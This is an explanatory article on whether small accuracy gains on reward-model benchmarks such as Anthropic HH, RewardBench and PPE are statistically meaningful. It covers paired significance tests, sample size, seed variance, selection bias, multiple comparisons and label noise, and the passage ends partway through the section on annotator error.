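# Are small accuracy gains on reward-model benchmarks meaningful? Testing them, and checking them with GPT-4 and other language-model judges

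## Reward models, preference tests and what an accuracy score counts

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a language model's answer. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of answer people prefer. They then use the scores to train another language model, called the policy, or to select among its answers. The reward model is used in place of human raters because training produces too many answers for people to rate them all.

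Researchers usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test cases in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Papers on new training methods often report gains of one to three percentage points, for instance from 70% to 72%. Such a gain may be due to chance in the selection of test cases, and even a real gain may make no difference to the answers users get.

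### From preference pairs to scores

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of them labeled as preferred. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One answer is "about six minutes, then cold water" and the other is "it depends on the egg". If a rater prefers the first, it is known in papers as the "chosen" answer and the second as the "rejected" answer.

The reward model takes the prompt with one answer and returns a number, then does the same separately with the other answer. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually build one: they replace a language model's final layer, which produces words, with a new layer that outputs a single number.

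To get from two scores to a prediction about a person's choice, most of this work relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B has the score $r_B$, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

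Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 in favour of A gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Training also needs a penalty, the loss, which is large whenever the formula gave a low probability to the choice that the rater made. For one pair it is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

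Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is logistic regression on score differences.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single reward score as the probability that an answer is correct. The formula does turn the difference between two scores into a probability, and Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared these probabilities with human choices held out of training. The predictions matched the choices very well for reward models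 trained only on helpfulness data. For models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, people preferred the higher-scoring answer slightly more often than the formula predicted.

### What accuracy counts

Accuracy throws the size of the gap away. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, write it in the standard form, here as a fraction:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[ r_i(\text{chosen}) > r_i(\text{rejected}) \right]$$

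$N$ is the number of test pairs, and the bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Here is the egg question with five invented scores for the six-minute answer, while the vague answer stays at 0.5:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Gap | Predicted probability of the rater's choice | Loss | Adds to the accuracy count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 |
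| 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0 |
| −3.5 | 0.5 | −4.0 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0 |

A reward model that gives the six-minute answer 0.6 gets the same credit as one that gives it 4.5. If the 0.6 fell to 0.4, the model would get no credit, although the predicted probability would have moved by only five percentage points. A rise in accuracy can therefore come from many near ties changing from wrong to right or from the correction of serious errors, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which. A new model can also have a much lower loss than the old one but exactly the same accuracy.

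Accuracy also depends on which answer pairs are compared. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines it for a particular prompt and distribution of answer pairs. During training, the reward model scores on-policy answers, which come from the policy being trained. Benchmarks mostly contain answers from other models, so their accuracy figures may mislead when those answers differ a lot from the policy's own.

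### What people use the scores for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, in which the policy produces n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues, who call this method rejection sampling, used it to produce answers for part of their data, most often with 16 answers per prompt. The result depends only on which answer scores highest, not by how much.

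In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it. A policy-gradient algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make answers with relatively high scores more probable and those with low scores less probable. Larger differences in score produce larger changes, so the size of these differences, which accuracy doesn't measure, affects what the policy learns.

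Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model in the training loop, but a reward model can be used beforehand to label the pairs. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) drew 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and scored them with nine reward models. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the chosen one, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. This produced nine training sets that differed only in which reward model labelled them.

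### Four tests

The "HH" in **Anthropic HH** stands for "helpful and harmless". Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's language models and saw two possible answers at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they picked the better answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, so the other answer counts as the preferred one. Workers could also rate the strength of their preference. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

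They set aside 5% of their main dataset for testing. The public test split holds about 8,500 pairs. Liu and colleagues' *Elephant in the Room* gives counts for its four parts that add up to 8,528, of which 2,307 concern harmlessness and 6,221 helpfulness. "Accuracy on HH" sometimes covers only some of these pairs. Lambert and colleagues, for example, use 6,192 pairs, all from the helpfulness side.

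Lambert's group, most of it at the Allen Institute for AI, built **RewardBench** from 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is better for a checkable reason. Chat (358 pairs) sets good answers against clearly weaker ones. Chat-Hard (456) contains trick questions and pairs in which the worse answer is polished but responds to a slightly different prompt. Safety (740) tests whether a refusal scores above a harmful answer, and whether a helpful answer scores above a refusal when the prompt only sounds dangerous. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code and mathematics with incorrect versions.

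The benchmark score is an average of section accuracies, so pairs in different sections carry different weights. Within Reasoning, the 447 mathematics pairs together count as much as the 984 code pairs. The original paper also adds a fifth section at half weight, Prior Sets, made up of older tests such as the HH helpfulness pairs. With these weights, a model can gain two percentage points overall by getting 41 more pairs right in Chat-Hard or about 177 more right in code. The score also depends on which sections are included. ArmoRM, the top model in the paper, scored 89.0% but would have scored 90.8% without Prior Sets.

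*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of them right, and gets credit only if the right one scores highest. Random scores would therefore get 25% on these prompts, compared with 50% on a test with pairs. The six domains are Factuality (475 prompts), Precise Instruction Following (160), Math (183), Safety (450), Focus (495), which tests whether answers stay on topic, and Ties (102).

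Ties is scored differently because its questions have several right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"). A model earns credit when all right answers score above all wrong ones, and further credit when the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Ties is the only part of these four tests where the size of a gap affects the result. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so 19 more correct prompts in Precise Instruction Following raise it as much as 59 more in Focus.

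**Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE)**, by Frick and colleagues, takes its pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The human-vote part of PPE has 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on answers by 20 models. Accuracy excludes tie votes, so it is computed on fewer than 16,038 pairs. The votes serve as the labels, and nobody verified that the winning answers were correct.

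### Two hundredths beside the spread between models

A gain of 0.02 is two percentage points. Its effect on a model's ranking depends on the benchmark and on the other models' scores. The RewardBench figures in the table below come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which tested its own reward models and many earlier ones on seven benchmarks.

| Test | Models | Lowest to highest accuracy or score | Source |
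|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Sets (HH helpfulness pairs and three other older tests, averaged) | the 8 purpose-trained reward models in the RewardBench top 20, 2024 | 71.4% to 75.3% | Lambert and colleagues |
| HH after filtering and relabelling with GPT-4 | 10 reward models, 2024 | 46.3% to 80.2% | Liu and colleagues, *Elephant in the Room* |
| RewardBench | 8 earlier open reward models, 2025 | 89.0% to 95.1% | Liu and colleagues, *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
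| RewardBench 2 | top 21 models, 2025 | 72.5% to 84.1% | Malik and colleagues |
| PPE human votes | 13 reward models, 2024 | 56.6% to 66.6% | Frick and colleagues |

A two-point difference looks small on the relabelled HH set, where scores span 34 points, partly because some of the models are very weak. A step from 70.2% to 72.2% there separates two neighbours in the ranking, Ziya-7B and Pythia-6.9B. On Prior Sets, which keeps the original labels, two points is half the gap between the worst and best of the better models. On RewardBench, where scores have crowded together near the top, it is about a third. One reason for the crowding is that the models are closely related. Liu and colleagues report in the Skywork study that 16 of the top 20 share a base model or have very similar training data.

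RewardBench 2 spreads the leaders out more, but nine of its top 21 models still score between 74.7% and 76.7%. A two-point gain in that range would change a model's rank considerably.

On PPE's human votes, a baseline that always prefers the longer answer reaches 59.8%, which is better than five of the 13 trained reward models. A model that scores 60% on this test may therefore owe its score to little more than a preference for longer answers. In one family of Skywork models, more than doubling the size, from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters, raised accuracy on the same votes by about two points, from 67.6% to 69.5%. A new loss function that achieved the same gain without a larger model would be well worth having, provided the gain was real.

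### An old model at 0.70 and a new one at 0.72

Suppose a team has a reward model with an accuracy of 0.70 on the HH test split, and trains a new one that gets 0.72 on the same pairs. If we round the size of the split to 8,550 pairs, the old model gave the preferred answer the higher score in 5,985 of them and the new model in 6,156, a net gain of 171 pairs. The team has to decide whether to replace the old model.

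The team needs to know whether a difference of 171 pairs is more than chance would produce, since another sample of conversations would have given both models somewhat different totals. Each label records a crowdworker's choice, and some of those choices name the worse answer, so a model can gain accuracy by agreeing with the mistakes. The team should also look at which pairs make up the gain, because correcting 171 near ties matters less than correcting 171 pairs in which a harmful answer had the higher score. Users see only the answers, so someone also has to use each reward model to select answers, or to train a model that writes them, and test whether people or a language model acting as judge prefer the answers obtained with the new one.

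## Testing whether the gain is larger than chance

A significance test compares the new model's gain of 171 pairs with the differences that equally good models would show just because of which test pairs happened to be chosen.

### The standard error of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. A developer wants to know the accuracy on the whole population, and the test gives an estimate of it. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of the error in that estimate. When every item counts as simply right or wrong, it is

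$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of items. For the old model, 0.70 on 8,550 pairs gives 0.0050, or half a percentage point. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side contains the population value in about 95% of samples, so the 95% confidence interval here runs from 69.0% to 71.0%. On the 456 Chat-Hard pairs of RewardBench, the same accuracy would have a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval from 65.8% to 74.2%.

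Language models often answer the same question differently on a second try, and Miller's formulas include this variation as another source of error. An ordinary reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so once it is trained, chance affects its measured accuracy only through the choice of pairs.

Some benchmarks now publish an interval for each model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow the tastes of individual users, gives an interval of roughly ±3 points for each model's accuracy in each domain. Two models that are two points apart would have overlapping intervals. The difference between them could still be significant, because both models scored the same items, and an unusually easy or hard set of items would tend to raise or lower both accuracies together.

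### Counting the pairs on which the models differ

Suppose we ignore this and treat the two HH scores as if they came from separate tests. The standard error of the difference is then

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{old}}^2 + SE_{\text{new}}^2} = \sqrt{0.00496^2 + 0.00486^2} = 0.0069$$

Dividing the gain by its standard error gives a z-score of 0.02/0.0069, or about 2.9. If two models are equally good, the z-score falls above 1.96 or below -1.96 in only 5% of comparisons. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, so the gain is significant even by this wasteful test.

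A better test starts by sorting the pairs by which model got them right. The counts below assume that the models differ on 12% of the pairs, but a real team would use the counts from its own results.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 5,557 | 428 |
| Old model wrong | 599 | 1,966 |

The 5,557 pairs that both models got right and the 1,966 that both got wrong contribute nothing to the gain. It comes entirely from the discordant items, the 1,027 pairs that one model got right and the other got wrong. Let $b$ be the number that only the new model got right (599) and $c$ the number that only the old model got right (428). Then

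$$\text{gain} = \frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{599 - 428}{8550} = 0.02$$

If the models were equally good, each discordant item would be like the toss of a fair coin, and $b - c$ would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{b + c}$. This is the basis of the test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947:

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{171}{\sqrt{1027}} \approx 5.3$$

Chance alone would produce a z-score this large about once in ten million comparisons. The standard error of the gain is $\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}\,/\,n$, or 0.0037, which gives a confidence interval of 1.3 to 2.7 points. Miller's more general formula, which uses the spread of the differences on individual questions, gives the same standard error and also works for tests with partial credit.

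The unpaired calculation amounts to assuming that 41% of the pairs are discordant, which is what we would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. Reward models built from the same base model on similar data usually disagree on far fewer pairs. In the running example, both tests lead to the same conclusion, but a one-point gain would be significant only in the paired test, where z is 2.7 instead of 1.4.

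The coding benchmark *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested seven language models on 100 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% (±3.7) and Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0% (±4.3), so their intervals overlap. But when the two are compared task by task, Fable leads by 6.5 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

The same two-point gain looks very different on Chat-Hard, where it amounts to nine of 456 items. With 12% discordant items again, there are 55 of them, and a gain of nine means a split of 32 to 23:

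$$z = \frac{9}{\sqrt{55}} \approx 1.2$$

With counts this small, it is safer to compute the coin-toss probability exactly. A fair coin tossed 55 times gives a split at least this uneven about 28% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 5.2.

A result like this doesn't show that the two models are equally good. To show that, the whole confidence interval has to lie within a margin small enough to ignore. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, set the margin at one percentage point. They tested whether accuracy changed when small reward models were trained on soft labels, which give a probability that the chosen answer is better instead of treating it as certain. On 22,561 test pairs, all 15 combinations of soft labels and training method stayed within the margin. Chat-Hard has far too few pairs to support such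 a claim.

### Averages over small domains

McNemar's formula doesn't apply directly to a benchmark score that averages over domains. The standard error of an unweighted average over $K$ domains is

$$SE_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 + \dots + SE_K^2}$$

The table applies it to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leading model on RewardBench 2, using the domain scores that Malik and colleagues published. Treating the Ties score as a plain accuracy is an approximation.

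| Domain | Prompts | Score | Standard error (points) | Share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6% | 1.7 | 6% |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 66.3% | 3.7 | 33% |
| Math | 183 | 77.6% | 3.1 | 23% |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7% | 0.8 | 2% |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4% | 0.6 | 1% |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2% | 3.9 | 35% |
| Average | 1,865 | 84.1% | 1.1 | |

The three smallest domains hold less than a quarter of the prompts but account for about 91% of the variance. As a result, the average is as noisy as a single test of about 1,140 prompts. Adding 500 prompts to Ties would reduce the noise a lot, while adding them to Focus would hardly change it.

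With a standard error of 1.1 points for each model, the unpaired standard error of a difference is about 1.5 points. The second-placed model is 2.0 points behind the leader, so z is only 1.3. From the published averages alone, we also can't distinguish any two of the nine models that score between 74.7% and 76.7%. A paired test on the results for individual prompts might separate some of them, because its standard error could be about half as large.

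Some researchers therefore propose publishing a range of ranks for each model. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) builds these ranges from hypothesis tests between models. A model that does not significantly beat any model near it in the table gets a range such as "8th to 16th", which reflects the uncertainty better than "11th".

### How many pairs a test needs

A team can work out in advance whether a test is large enough. The power of a test is the probability that it finds a real gain of a given size significant. Miller gives a general formula for the number of questions. For a reward model with right-or-wrong items it reduces, almost exactly, to

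$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, d}{\delta^2}$$

Here $d$ is the share of discordant items and $\delta$ the gain to detect. For the usual threshold of 5% and a power of 80%, the two z-values are 1.96 and 0.84, and their sum squared is 7.85. With 12% discordant items, a gain of two points needs

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.12}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}350$$

pairs. A gain of one point needs four times as many, about 9,400. Miller's own example, with slightly different assumptions and a difference of three points, comes to 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. That is too few for most of the gains in papers on reward models.

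Turned round, the formula gives the smallest gain that a test of fixed size will detect 80% of the time:

| Test | Items | Smallest gain with 12% discordant (points) | With 25% discordant (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH, whole test split | 8,550 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| HH, helpfulness | 6,221 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| HH, harmlessness | 2,307 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 456 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 7.7 | 11.1 |

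The number of test items needed to detect a gain depends a good deal on the share that are discordant. If a new model corrects some of the old one's mistakes and otherwise agrees with it, a much smaller test can detect the gain than if it had the same accuracy but made very different mistakes.

Small tests also exaggerate the gains they find. On Chat-Hard, a true gain of two points would reach significance in only about 23% of samples. An observed gain has to be at least 3.3 points to be significant, so any significant gain would overstate the true gain by more than half.

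### Repeated prompts, style variants and the bootstrap

All the formulas so far assume independent items. HH breaks this assumption, because several test pairs can come from one conversation. If the new model handles that conversation's topic better, it may do better on all of those pairs.

RewardBench's 984 code pairs are a more extreme case because they consist of only 164 programming problems, each in six programming languages. If the differences between two models have a correlation of 0.5 across the languages of a problem, the standard error is 1.9 times as large as the simple formula gives, and the 984 pairs provide as much information as about 280 independent ones. The simple formula also understates the standard error for benchmarks that present the same answers in several styles, such as short, long and heavily formatted.

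The remedy is a clustered standard error. Let $d_i$ be 1 if only the new model got pair $i$ right, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar{d}$ be the average of these values, which is the gain. Then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}} \Big( \sum_{i \in \text{cluster}} (d_i - \bar{d}) \Big)^2}$$

The formula adds the differences within a cluster before squaring the total, so three wins in one conversation contribute roughly 9 to the outer sum, compared with roughly 3 if they came from separate conversations.

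Miller compared clustered and simple standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times as large. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 math questions, each in ten languages, and only 1.1 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. Clustering often affects paired comparisons less than it affects these single scores, because difficulty shared by both models cancels out. On HH, clustering would have to make the standard error 2.7 times as large before the two-point gain stopped being significant.

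Lin and colleagues handled repeated prompts differently, averaging the results within each prompt and then weighting every prompt equally. This changes the quantity being measured, since a prompt with ten pairs no longer counts ten times as much as a prompt with one.

The paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a special formula. A program draws 8,550 pairs at random from the test set, with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the difference between the two models' accuracies on this draw. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. Both models must be scored on the same draw each time, or the advantage of pairing is lost.

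If the pairs come in clusters, the program draws whole conversations instead of single pairs. For a score that averages over domains, it resamples within each domain and then averages the results. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, uses this method for its scores. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many independent questions, where the formula gives practically the same answer. The bootstrap is most useful for scores with unequal weights, like those of RewardBench.

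Vrdoljak and colleagues used 2,000 draws for each comparison on their coding benchmark. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, was 3.6 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but the interval ran from −1.4 to +9.7. They also ran a permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of each task's difference and counts how often a lead of that size results, and got a probability of 0.20. For right-or-wrong items, this test is the same as McNemar's coin toss.

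### What another training run would give

All these tests compare two finished models, so the team can use them to decide whether to replace the old model with this particular new one. A paper on a new training method usually makes the broader claim that using the method again would also produce a better model. Testing that claim requires accounting for chance differences between training runs as well as chance in the choice of test items.

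Training a reward model involves random choices, such as the starting values of the new final layer and the order of the training pairs. A number called the seed determines these choices. With another seed, the same method and data produce a model with slightly different accuracy. A lucky seed could therefore make the new model more accurate even if its method is no better. On a very large test set, this advantage would be highly significant in McNemar's test, because the two models really do differ in accuracy.

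*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model with the same recipe, changing only the random seed. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar.

For reward models, the best figures come from a Google team. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were studying ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, and so needed many models that differed only in their seeds. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times on HH helpfulness data. That made 25 reward models per size:

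| Size (parameters) | Mean accuracy on HH helpfulness | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 66.7% | 0.7 |
| 770 million | 68.5% | 0.4 |
| 3 billion | 69.2% | 0.6 |

Increasing the model size from 770 million to 3 billion parameters raised the mean by 0.7 points, slightly more than the standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs with different seeds. With that standard deviation, two single runs of the same method will differ by at least one point in about 24% of comparisons, and by at least two points in about 2%. A team that always starts from the same pretrained model may see less variation, since part of the variation here comes from pretraining.

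The spread can be larger on tests that differ from the training data. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loss called NormBT. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss tends to make only small updates for pairs whose answers the model represents similarly, such as a correct program and a near copy with one bug, and NormBT scales these updates up. With five seeds per method, NormBT raised the RewardBench average from 68.15% to 69.62%, which the paper reports as a gain of 1.46 points (±0.61). Almost all of the gain came from the Reasoning category, which rose by 5.16 points (±2.13).

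If the ± figures are standard errors, as in the paper's accompanying plot, the overall gain is 2.4 standard errors. With only five runs per method, a gain must exceed 2.31 standard errors to be significant, instead of 1.96, so this one just passes. It would not pass if we matched the runs by seed, because five matched differences require 2.78. The gain also appeared in all four combinations of base model and training data in the main experiments, ranging from 1.2 to 1.7 points, which is stronger evidence than the seeds alone provide. If both methods vary equally, the ± figures also imply that single runs have a standard deviation of about 1 point on the RewardBench average and more than 3 points on Reasoning.

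To combine the two kinds of luck, add their variances. If $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ are the standard deviations between runs and $k$ is the number of runs per method, then

$$SE_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{items}}^2 + \frac{s_{\text{old}}^2}{k} + \frac{s_{\text{new}}^2}{k}}$$

Here is the running example again, with the paired item error of 0.37 points and a gain of two points between the average accuracies of the two methods:

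| Standard deviation between runs | z with 1 run each | z with 3 runs each | z with 5 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.7 points | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 1.0 points | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

For a single run of each method, the z-score has shrunk from 5.3 to between 1.4 and 2.9. More test pairs would hardly help, since most of the remaining error comes from training. The formula slightly overstates the error because part of the spread between runs comes from the limited number of test pairs, which is therefore counted twice. The team can avoid this by averaging each pair's result over the runs before computing the item error.

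With one run per method, the team can't measure the spread between runs and has to borrow a figure from elsewhere. Three runs give only a rough estimate, because the true standard deviation can be anywhere from half to six times the estimated value. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) plots standard deviations from three training runs and treats gains of several standard deviations as probably significant. That may well be right for large gains, but the estimate is too uncertain to judge gains of one or two points.

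Repeated runs can't replace a large test either. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) describes a language-model judge that uses written criteria, which a program derives from preference examples. Its scores on RewardBench 2 varied by only 0.35 points across five complete reruns, but the standard error from the choice of prompts is about three times that. The reported gain of 6.53 points is too large for either source of variation to explain, but a one-point gain would not be, even with the same small variation between runs.

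The formula above needs the spread in accuracy, not the spread in the scores that reward models give. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings and found that they gave widely varying scores to one answer about the creators of Superman. Some of this variation may be harmless, since only the differences between a model's scores matter.

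### The best of twenty configurations

Developers of a new method usually try several learning rates, numbers of passes through the data and settings of the method itself, then report the configuration with the highest score. Even if all the configurations are equally good, the highest score will be above their true accuracy, because it is the one that chance raised most.

If 20 equally good configurations have independent errors, the best score is on average 1.9 standard errors above the true value, which is 0.9 points on HH. The excess is 1.2 standard errors for five configurations and 2.5 for 100. In practice the errors aren't independent, because an easy sample of pairs raises all 20 scores without favoring any of them. If any two of the models disagree on 12% of the pairs, the best score is about 0.5 points too high on HH and 2.1 points too high on Chat-Hard. A two-point gain on Chat-Hard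 could therefore come entirely from picking the best score among 20 equally good models.

A lucky seed can also inflate the gain when the claim is about the method. If scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the best of 20 runs will score about 1.1 points above the average. The developer can keep that model and benefit from whatever part of its lead is real, but another run of the same configuration will probably score lower.

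Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this bias for public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked all the systems on it, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded the same system's score on the full benchmark. The average excess, adjusted for the smaller sample, is their estimate of the bias. Across 14 benchmarks, none of them for reward models, the winning scores were an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. The largest estimate was for a test with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that.

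A simpler protection is to choose the configuration on one set of pairs and report its accuracy on another. Xu and colleagues did this as a check, splitting each benchmark in half at random. On average, the configuration that scored highest on the first half scored 2.4 points lower on the second. To support a claim about a method, the team should also retrain the chosen configuration with new seeds, because using a second set of pairs corrects only for luck on the first set.

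Selection biases the comparison most when only one method benefits from it. If the new method gets 20 attempts and the old one gets a single run with its default settings, the 1.1 points from the example above are added to the reported gain. If the old method gets five attempts, about 0.4 points of that bias remain. Giving both methods the same number of attempts cancels the bias on average, provided their scores vary equally. It also prevents the old method from doing badly just because nobody looked for a good learning rate.

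Xie and colleagues searched widely for the best learning rate for the ordinary loss. In their main results, they kept NormBT's own setting, which controls how quickly a running average adapts, at its default of 0.9, even though 0.85 scored slightly higher. Across the values they tried for this setting, the RewardBench average ranged from 72.53% to 73.62%, compared with 72.25% for the ordinary loss, so the gain could have been anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4 points depending on the value chosen.

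Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and report the best one, across settings and seeds, for each combination of base model and training data. With the combined training data, the best models built on three successive stages of the language model Tulu 3 8B scored 68.2%, 68.7% and 68.7%. They did most of their early searching on the first stage, which gave it more chances of a high score by luck. A half-point difference between these best scores is no evidence that one stage is a better starting point.

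### Several benchmarks at once

A team that tests the new model on four benchmarks has four chances of a lucky result. With independent tests and a threshold of 5% each, the chance of at least one significant gain between equally good models is 19%. With ten benchmarks it is 40%. A team faces the same problem within a single benchmark if it searches each domain for a gain.

Holm's method corrects for this, and Vrdoljak and colleagues used it for their comparisons with the leading model. For each test, they calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the models were equally good, and sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests, they compare the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stop at the first p-value that is larger than its threshold. Suppose the new model has p-values of 0.0000001 on HH, 0.02 on RewardBench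 2, 0.03 on PPE and 0.28 on Chat-Hard (the middle two are invented). HH passes easily. The 0.02 is larger than 0.05/3, or 0.0167, so the procedure stops there, and the gains on RewardBench 2 and PPE don't count as significant, although each would have if tested alone.

The method remains valid when the benchmarks overlap. Malik and colleagues point out that RM-Bench, reWordBench and M-RewardBench all reuse prompts from RewardBench and change the style, wording or language. Gains on all four are therefore much weaker evidence than gains on four unrelated tests. If the team cares mainly about one benchmark, it can name that benchmark before training, test it at the full 5% level, and apply the correction only to the others.

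## Wrong labels, disagreeing annotators and the highest reachable score

A significance test treats the test labels as correct. If a crowdworker picked the worse of two answers, a reward model that scores the better one higher is marked wrong on that pair, and a larger test set with the same kind of labels doesn't fix this. The team with the two-point gain on HH therefore needs to know roughly how many labels are wrong and whether the errors are random.

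### How often people agree

Most preference questions have no answer key, so researchers judge the labels by how often two people choose the same answer. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. On HH, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on average. They had selected the crowdworkers for their writing, not their choices. The 63% comes from about 320 test pairs, so its 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 68%. The researchers also suspected that these pairs were unrepresentative, because their reward model scored several points lower on them than on the full test set.

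New raters agree with the HH labels even less. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people on the recruitment site Prolific to judge 20 HH test pairs each, all with fairly short answers. They chose the same answer as the original crowdworker 56.1% of the time. On four of the 20 pairs, Wu used the next page to show them the answer they had rejected, describe it as their choice, and ask them to justify it. They noticed the switch in only 9% of these cases. Many of the preferences were apparently so weak that people would defend the opposite choice a moment later.

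Better training helps labellers agree, up to a point. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI had labellers compare summaries of Reddit posts. They gave the labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and dismissed the weakest. They estimate that the labellers agreed with the researchers on about 73% of the training comparisons and with each other on 72%. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on a subset they had labelled heavily. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they discussed a comparison first.

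Low agreement can come from incorrect preferences or from ambiguous ones, a distinction drawn in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). A label is incorrect if it favors answer B when nine people in ten would prefer answer A. If people are evenly split, the preference is ambiguous and neither label is wrong, but no reward model can predict the rater's choice better than a coin toss.

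### What random errors do to a gain

Suppose each test label is wrong with probability $e$, whatever the answers look like. A reward model with true accuracy $a$ gets credit when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong:

$$\text{observed accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

Even a perfect model would score only $1-e$, and every true gain shrinks by the factor $1-2e$.

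We can estimate $e$ from the agreement between two raters. If both err equally often and independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

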